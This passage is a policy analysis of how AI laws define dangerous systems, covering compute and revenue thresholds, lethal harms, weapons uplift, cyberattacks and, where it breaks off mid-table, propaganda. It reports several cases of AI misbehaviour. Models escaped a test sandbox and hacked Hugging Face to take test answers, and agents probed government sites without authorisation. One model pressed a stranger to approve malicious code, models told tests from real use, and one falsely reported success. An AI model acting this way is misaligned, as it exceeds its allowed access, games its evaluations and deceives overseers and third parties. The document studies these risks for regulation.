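All four readings require facts that nobody has before a model exists and that testing may not fully reveal afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Lawmakers therefore use proxies, which are features that are easier to observe and that they hope indicate danger.

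The most common proxy for capability is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, although its developer can argue otherwise. California and the other two states with frontier AI laws set the threshold at 10^26.

Compute has practical advantages because a developer can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can sometimes check it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider both factors, along with simplicity, when it reviews the definitions each year.

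It is less certain how well compute tracks dangerous capability, and there are few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues find that more compute in initial training still makes models more capable, which supports using it as a rough filter, but that improvements increasingly come from later techniques, including letting a model do more computation while answering. SB 53 counts the developer's later training towards the 10^26 threshold but not the computation a model does in use. A model just under the threshold could therefore become considerably more capable without crossing it.

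Another problem is that the same skill may take less compute over time. If the compute needed halved every year (an assumed rate), a skill that took 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in a little over three years. California's legislature anticipated something like this, acknowledging in its findings (which AGORA reproduces with the law) that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

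A single number also can't distinguish one danger from another. Bengio and colleagues call current capabilities "jagged" because models that excel at some hard tasks fail at easier ones. Compute looks like a poor guide to whether a model is inclined to cause harm. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would presumably fall on the same side of any compute threshold, but one tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's simulations and the other in 0.3%. Compute may matter more for whether a model that is inclined to attack can carry out the attack. Attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra as the models became more capable, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical barriers held the weaker ones back. They did not compare the models' training compute, so this is only indirect evidence about the role of compute.

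Revenue is a different kind of proxy because it mainly indicates which developers can afford to comply. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for frontier developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A company with $450 million in revenue could train an identical model and avoid those duties, though it would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. Revenue may also give some indication of reach, since companies with many customers tend to earn more, but a free model that anyone can download may have enormous reach and earn nothing.

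The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal bill from September 2026 that has not become law, defines superintelligence by traits of the system itself. In their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar define it partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. They include AI that people could easily modify to reach that level, so capability here also covers skills a system does not yet have.

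The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). Others are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

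Reason objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is true of most safety rules, and waiting for the harm makes little sense if it could be catastrophic. Its stronger objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that people already use, since they have said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. The sponsors may accept that result, since they also want to pause advanced AI development, but the penalties run to 20 years in prison and the boundaries are vague. Almost any fluent chatbot can deceive a human, but far fewer models are inclined to create fake identities and press a stranger to approve malicious code, as Mythos 5 did.

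Traits indicate danger more directly than compute or revenue, because they describe what a system can do. That also makes them harder to measure. A developer can add up its training compute or revenue, but someone has to test a model to learn whether it can greatly accelerate research or help design a weapon.

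## Lethal harm, from one death to mass casualties

Rule-makers who define dangerous AI nearly always mention death but often don't say how many deaths. OMB listed death among the harms that could make AI safety-impacting and set no minimum, while California counts only risks to more than 50 people. Without a minimum, one category may have to cover a driverless car that hits a cyclist, a chatbot that someone confided in before dying by suicide, and a model that could help build a weapon able to kill thousands.

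### One death as a trigger

A single death is enough to make an AI incident "serious" under the EU AI Act's reporting rules. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, including "the death of a person" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. Suppose an AI system misses a tumour on a scan, a doctor relies on the result and sends the patient home, and the patient dies a year later. The death probably counts, even though the doctor made the decision. It is less clear whether it would count if the doctor had also ignored two other warning signs. According to DLA Piper, industry has criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

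The Act sets one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields points out that the European Commission's draft guidance covers only the first. The Commission planned to apply that duty from August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems and may have delayed the duty too.

For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists reporting deadlines of 2 days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days after a death, and 15 days after serious harm to someone's health. The deadlines don't follow the order of severity, presumably because a failing power grid can keep hurting people while officials wait for the report.

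A death is easy to recognise, which makes it a convenient trigger for a report, but the possibility of a death is much less useful for deciding in advance which systems are dangerous. A navigation app could send a driver onto a flooded road, and a recipe chatbot could give too short a cooking time for chicken. A category that covers every system that could kill somebody, however unlikely that is, would include a large share of the AI that people use.

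The table applies three possible rules to three invented cases.

| Case | Report any death | Report more than 50 deaths | Assess any risk of more than 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi kills a cyclist | Yes | No | No |
| A teenager dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot | Yes, if there is a link | No | No |
| Police stop a man who used a model to plan a chemical attack on a station | No | No | Yes |

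A rule that requires a report after any death covers the taxi and perhaps the chatbot, but not the foiled attack, because nobody died. If the police had failed to stop it, the first report could have been about hundreds of deaths. Such a rule suits harms that kill people one at a time, because the first few deaths can serve as a warning.

A high death threshold makes it easier to establish the cause. Investigators can usually find out what killed 50 people in the same incident, but when one user of a popular product dies, the product may have had nothing to do with it.

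### Physical systems: driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis and publishes statistics on their crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

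The human figures come from police reports in the same areas. Waymo's researchers left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because US officials estimate that 32% of these are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%. They did not make this correction for serious injuries.

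This is good evidence, even though it comes from the company itself. Academic journals have reviewed the method, and other researchers can check the results against crash reports that companies must file with the US government. But the comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The five areas also get little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

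The statistics are less informative about deaths than about injuries, because Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has covered. If a driverless fleet had one death or five over that distance, chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence about deaths alone is therefore still fairly thin, and most of the confidence in the fleet's safety comes from the injury data.

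Someone also has to decide which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a crash in Dallas in which, according to police, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's method counts crashes in which another party hits its car, whoever was at fault, so a death like this would go into the statistics. It probably wouldn't meet the EU's wording, since nothing suggests that the AI system led to the death. (EU vehicle law covers most cars separately, so this only tests the wording.)

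A trigger of one death also leaves out the deaths that a system prevents. If a fleet of self-driving cars kills one person over a distance in which human drivers would have killed three, the regulator receives a report of the one death but not of the two deaths avoided. The report is still useful because the cause may be a fault that an engineer can fix, but it would be a poor reason to take the cars off the road.

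Medical devices are harder to judge than cars, partly because they have no equivalent of data on police-reported crashes per mile driven. An AI system that sets the dose on an insulin pump treats people who are already ill, and some of them will die whatever it does. Researchers would need to compare the pump's users with similar patients on ordinary treatment to find out whether it contributed to any deaths.

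### Conversations before a suicide

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had ties to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so the court never decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

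In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The same month, other plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

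Plaintiffs in such cases usually have to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the death. Causation has two parts. Plaintiffs must show that the person would not have died without the product or, in California, that the product was a substantial factor in the death. They must also show that the law should hold the company responsible. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieves others of legal responsibility. There are exceptions, such as when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, and plaintiffs can argue that a company should have foreseen the danger to vulnerable users.

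These cases are unusual because lawyers can read transcripts of exactly what the chatbot wrote and when, but the transcripts cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

The number of suicides among a chatbot's users doesn't show whether the chatbot caused any of them. About 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If a chatbot had 500 million users with the same rate, about 45,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have talked to it about their distress. The chatbot may also have persuaded other people to get help, but those cases don't lead to lawsuits.

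Even a real effect can be impossible to prove in an individual case. Suppose a chatbot raises the suicide rate in a group of vulnerable users from 10 to 15 per 100,000, so that a third of the deaths would not have happened without it. Civil courts ask whether causation is more likely than not, and on these figures alone the chance that the chatbot caused any one death is only one in three. Every family could lose its case, even though the chatbot had caused many deaths. If the rate rose from 10 to 25, the chance would be 60% and every family could win. Courts also consider the details of each case, so transcripts could make that chance much higher or lower.

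A regulator can act on weaker evidence than a court. Under the deadlines that act legal lists, a developer must report a death if there is a reasonable suspicion that its model caused it. If a chatbot's underlying model falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules, its developer might therefore have to report a suicide even if no court would hold the developer responsible. That seems right, because a report burdens a developer much less than a finding of liability, and a regulator with hundreds of reports could look for patterns that a single family could never show.

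### Help with weapons

There is no publicly known case of AI helping someone kill people with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Researchers instead measure "uplift", which is how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. Uplift is another term for marginal contribution, and it also depends on a baseline.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic test so far. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance can easily explain.

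The trial does not show that models are useless to novices, because only nine people in total finished the core tasks and the study could have missed a fairly large effect. People with models got further through nearly every task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models make success less likely, to 2.62.

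An improvement of 1.4 times on each task could compound over a series of tasks. If three tasks were independent and a novice had a 20% chance of success at each, the novice would complete all three 0.8% of the time. With a 28% chance at each, this would rise to 2.2%, or 2.7 times as high. The tasks are probably not independent, because someone who is careful at one tends to be careful at the next. Hong and colleagues estimated an improvement of only 1.3 times for completing the whole core sequence, and that estimate was also uncertain.

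Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a very different result for biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave 57 novices difficult problems, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

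Both studies can be right, because a model can explain a procedure well to someone who then contaminates the sample. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also describes AI systems that can plan and run experiments in automated laboratories, which could make a person's manual skill matter less.

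Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In this study, led by researchers at Amazon, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan from the start and when they used it to revise an existing one.

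Only one of the four kinds of weapon met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a second round of tests it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The study is large and has clear rules, but nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked. Amazon also had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product.

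Most of this evidence concerns models from 2025, and newer ones are more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It describes this judgement as conservative and says the capability is hard to establish with confidence. It also concludes that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, partly because the model makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. The experts who tested the model disagreed widely. Two chemists compared its help to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it a score of zero.

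Bengio and colleagues report that several developers acted on this kind of evidence in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a far lower standard of proof than a family has to meet in court, but it is defensible because the harm could be enormous and nobody can wait for a first case to study.

### One category or several

The simplest argument for one category is that a death is equally bad however it happens. A general-purpose model can also cause deaths in more than one way. The same chatbot might talk to a suicidal teenager and answer a would-be poisoner's questions. If separate teams assessed these dangers under separate rules, neither would see all the harm the product could do. Separate categories can also leave gaps. If a home-care robot talked a confused patient out of taking heart medicine and the patient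 died, the death would result from a conversation, even though the robot is a physical machine.

The main argument for several categories is that no single threshold works for all of these deaths. A regulator that counted only incidents with more than 50 deaths would ignore a fleet of cars that killed 2,000 people one at a time. If the threshold were one death, the regulator would get many reports about road accidents and none about weapons until an attack succeeded.

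The evidence differs as well. A regulator can reasonably ask a car company for crash rates over millions of miles. The developer of a model that might help with weapons has no such record, and should never have one, so it can offer only trials with volunteers and experts' opinions. Those would be a poor substitute for crash rates from a company whose cars had been on the road for years. For chatbots, the most useful evidence would probably be a comparison of similar people who do and don't use them.

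These arguments are partly about two different questions, whether a system needs a closer look and what evidence is enough. One broad category seems workable for the first, since we can ask whether a taxi, a chatbot or a weapons adviser could plausibly kill someone. It doesn't work if it also determines the evidence required. OMB's single category came close to this problem because agencies had to apply the same minimum practices to every safety-impacting use, though an officer could waive some of them.

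A regulator with one category would still have to decide how to divide its time among the dangers, and expected deaths give little help. If a model adds a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that somebody carries out an attack that kills 100,000 people, it adds 100 expected deaths a year, more than many traffic hazards cause. But studies of uplift are too imprecise to distinguish that chance from one in 100,000, which would mean only one expected death a year. Estimates based on crash data, by contrast, improve as vehicles drive more miles.

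## Cyberattacks as a defining harm

Assessors have many real cyberattacks to study, unlike attacks with biological weapons, but almost all are far too small to count as societal in scale. The FBI received about 859,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. Many of these complaints were about online fraud, so break-ins account for only part of the total. The combined losses are well above California's $1 billion threshold, but they come from hundreds of thousands of separate crimes.

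Most cyberattacks do limited damage because they affect only one victim. A criminal who locks one law firm's files has to start again to attack another, because the second firm has different software, passwords and security flaws. An attack becomes societal when the damage spreads further, which can happen through code that spreads by itself, a supplier that many organisations depend on, or a computer that controls physical infrastructure.

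### How a few attacks grew so large

NotPetya, released in June 2017, was malicious software that copied itself between computers and destroyed their data. The US and British governments blamed Russia's military, which was apparently aiming at Ukraine. Because the software spread on its own, the attackers did not have to choose most of its victims or even know they existed. Within hours it had reached companies around the world that had no part in the conflict. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and it lost up to $300 million. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

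The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 caused harm across the United States without having to spread to other companies. Change passes bills and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and it handled about 15 billion transactions a year. When criminals locked its systems, clinics could no longer get paid. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. Change's owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion. The criminals also took data on about 190 million people.

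Attacks on physical infrastructure have done less damage so far than these two. In December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours. Such attacks could do more harm than they have so far, because an attacker who took control of a dam or chemical plant could kill people directly.

Hospitals have officially linked only one death to a cyberattack, and the link was indirect. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result caused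 by the attack.

An earlier German case shows why "contributing factor" is a careful phrase. In 2020 a woman died after an attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital diverted her ambulance to another city. Prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide but concluded she was so ill that the delay had probably made no difference. The true number of deaths from hospital attacks could well be higher than one, because if a postponed scan lets a tumour grow for two months, the patient may die years later, and nobody would think to connect the death with the attack.

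### From assistant to attacker

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., February 2026) concluded that AI systems could not yet run a cyberattack from start to finish on their own. The attacks documented by then supported this conclusion. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had breached a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps, and the model sometimes produced false reports of success.

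The judgement was out of date within two months, at least for weakly defended networks. AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

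Both ranges were small and undefended, and AISI had deliberately left weaknesses in The Last Ones. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the range without human help in every run they completed.

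| Results published | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
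| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra a little earlier. $10,000 would pay for about 60 attacks at $168 each.

Other measurements also show models getting better at hacking. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, rather than nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The security firm Irregular uses real systems for some of its tests. Its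 *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

These results do not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company's network, because AISI tested it with its safeguards against hacking switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. Nobody was monitoring and defending the network, and the range was smaller than most corporate networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, so the result is closer to what an intruder could do after getting a foothold. However, AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, and real companies often have weaker defences than Zero Energy.

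These tests also do not directly measure societal harm. Each range simulates a single organisation, so a perfect score shows that a model can attack one company in ways that criminals already attack thousands. Three successes in ten attempts on Cooling Tower are worrying because that range is relevant to attacks on physical infrastructure. The ranges provide little evidence about whether a model could make an attack spread by itself, or identify a supplier whose failure would stop a whole industry.

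### OpenAI's agents outside the laboratory

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

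OpenAI (2026) had been measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, with their usual restrictions reduced. The test environment was not supposed to give them direct access to the internet. The models found a way out of it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and took the answers from its production database. As in AISI's test incident that month, nobody had asked the agents to attack an outsider.

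OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". It found that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. A week after the announcement, it had identified nothing else of similar severity. Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, and its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI's account describes an extreme effort by the models to get a good score. The word "rogue" in the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) could suggest something broader, that the models had turned against their developer.

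In September, OpenAI disclosed that the continuing review had found its agents interacting in unexpected ways with two US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and with Census Bureau data. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's finding that the agents had read only public information and had not used SEC credentials or changed anything. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) describes the access as unauthorised but also reports that the agencies found no exposure of private data.

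Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a simple hack on a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI.

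These incidents settle the point that Bengio and colleagues left open in February. Models have now carried out a long attack on a real company without a person directing it, even though the company had competent defenders. But those defenders caught them, a result the simulations could not have shown.

### The harm measured against the thresholds

The table compares the main cases with the three state laws' thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

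| Attack | Death or serious injury | Losses | Above either threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | None established | More than $10 billion | Very probably, for damage |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | None established | About $3.1 billion for its owner | Doubtful |
| Synnovis, 2024 | One death linked to the attack | About £33 million for the company | No |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | None reported | No published figure | Almost certainly not |
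| US government websites, 2026 | None | None found | No |

The attack on Change Healthcare disrupted medical care across a country of more than 330 million people, but most of the $3.1 billion was the cost of responding to the attack and of lost business. A court might not accept either of these, or the delayed payments to hospitals, as damage to property. A law that counts destroyed computers but not stopped services fits NotPetya much better than it fits an attack on a supplier, though attacks on suppliers may be the more likely way for a cyberattack to hurt a society.

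Neither NotPetya nor the Hugging Face break-in meets California's definition, which counts only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. NotPetya did enough damage, but people planned and released it, so the law probably wouldn't cover a model that merely helped them. The models at Hugging Face acted without such oversight, but the damage was small. No case in the table involves both an unsupervised AI attacker and losses above the threshold.

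That does not settle whether the models pose a catastrophic risk, because the definition depends on what could foreseeably happen. Damage can spread through Hugging Face because many companies build products from files they download there. The agents were trying to get test answers and had no use for those files. If somebody had given similar agents a destructive goal, the result might have been much worse, although doing $1 billion of damage would have taken many more steps and given defenders more chances to notice. The incident seems to justify treating the risk as real, but it provides little evidence of how large the risk is.

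### The same skill for attack and defence

Software developers and attackers look for the same flaws, so a model that is good at finding them is useful to both. This dual-use problem is more severe for hacking than for most dangers in this field, because defenders rarely need the ability to cause the harm they are guarding against. A bank, however, does need a model that is good at breaking into banks, so that it can test its own security.

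In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by withholding Mythos Preview from the public and offering it to selected organisations that maintain important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this approach "differential access".

The early results looked impressive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 monthly average in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks.

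Epoch AI warns against crediting all of this to the model. Glasswing also brought a surge of money, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

The advance was clearer in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. On Epoch AI's index of about 15 hacking benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Exploits can help defenders as well as attackers, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves engineers from chasing false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this may be much of Mythos Preview's practical value to defenders.

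Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends a good deal on how fast people install patches. Suppose a widely used program has 200 serious flaws, and attackers without AI would have found 15 of them. Defenders with early access to a new model find and patch 180. Attackers then get a similar model and find half of the remaining 20. Customers who install every patch are safer than before, facing 10 dangerous flaws instead of 15. Customers who install none could face 100, if the attackers' model also finds half of the patched flaws. Hospitals and water companies with old equipment are often slow to install patches, and attacks on them are the most likely to hurt somebody.

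Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce safeguards afterwards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the latest jumps in ability.

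Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own code and networks first, with full access and no need to hide. AISI's engineers spent two weeks using frontier models on a copy of their research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will come from whatever AI does not do well, such as niche skills or recruiting an insider. This is plausible, though there are fewer such things than there used to be.

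### Capability, access or net effect

A definition of dangerous hacking systems could be based on what a model can do, who can get it to do so, or whether it makes the world more or less secure overall. These criteria would give different results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rates the model's hacking capability as "Critical", the top level of its *Preparedness Framework*, and AISI's results support that rating. But the public version has tighter safeguards, and only vetted security professionals can get the more permissive one. Nobody yet knows the model's net effect on security.

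The argument for counting capability is that an assessor can test it before release. The Hugging Face break-in strengthens this argument, because a definition based on public access would have missed one of the models involved, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The usual objection is that the best defensive tools also have this capability, so a rule would burden models that Mozilla and other software makers want. That objection is strong against a ban but weaker against a category that only calls for closer assessment, since a valuable tool can still need checking.

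Capability needs a more precise definition than skill at hacking, though. A model that can break into one poorly defended company is a serious nuisance, but if that were enough to qualify, the category would soon include most good coding models. Better evidence of societal danger would be a model's ability to compromise industrial control systems or suppliers on which many others depend, or to launch attacks that keep spreading without further instructions.

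Those who would include access in the definition can point out that the same model posed very different risks in the hands of Glasswing's partners and on the open internet. If a developer gets no credit for vetting users and monitoring what they do, it has less reason to do either. Access can also distinguish between two equally capable models when anyone can download one of them. Its weakness as a test is still that it can change quickly.

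A model's net effect on cyberattacks is the measure closest to what people care about. If a model enabled 20 attacks a year and prevented 100, keeping it from defenders would leave the world less secure. But someone would have to estimate both numbers before release, and even with two months of data to look back on, Epoch AI could not separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of the money spent on it.

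An average can also hide the harm that the category is meant to identify. Suppose a model saves companies $2 billion a year by stopping ordinary break-ins, but adds a 2% chance each year that someone causes $50 billion of damage with an attack like NotPetya. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, which leaves a net gain of $1 billion. A regulator might sensibly allow the model on those figures, but it would be strange to exclude it from the systems capable of societal harm when it adds the risk of an attack five times as costly as the worst on record.

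So capability for attacks that can spread beyond one victim seems the best test for deciding which models to examine. Access matters more for choosing safeguards, and net effect matters more for deciding whether to restrict a model that has already been assessed. A developer could still object that it cannot know in advance whether its model has this capability. AISI had the same difficulty when it expected Zero Energy to stay unsolved for much longer than it did.

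## Propaganda and manipulative content as a defining harm

Harm from propaganda can be harder to identify than harm from a cyberattack, which usually leaves evidence such as stolen files or stopped machines. A successful propaganda campaign may leave only changed opinions, and people also change their opinions for good reasons. This makes it hard to decide whether persuasive AI belongs in the same category as AI that can attack a power grid. Rule-makers disagree on this, as the EU's Code of Practice makes developers assess "harmful manipulation", while California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it.

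### Four overlapping terms

Persuasion is the broadest term in this debate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot that sets out good evidence for a sugar tax and leaves the reader to weigh it is persuading rationally. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

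Disinformation is false information that people spread to deceive. If the person spreading it believes it, the usual word is misinformation. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong election date because its training data are old has misinformed the voter without anyone intending to deceive them.

*Propaganda and Persuasion*, a textbook by Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, defines propaganda roughly as a systematic effort to shape what people think and do for the benefit of whoever is behind it. Propaganda doesn't have to be false. A government can mislead a country by publicising every crime by an immigrant and none by anyone else, even if every report is true.

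The table applies the terms to four invented cases and one real one, the fake phone calls. In January 2024, a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a recorded message in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary.

| Case | Persuasion | Manipulation | Disinformation | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a voter sound evidence for a tax | Yes | No | No | No |
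| A chatbot gives the wrong election date by mistake | No | No | No | No |
| A ministry's bots pose as citizens and post only true stories about immigrants' crimes | Yes | Yes | Only about who is posting | Yes |
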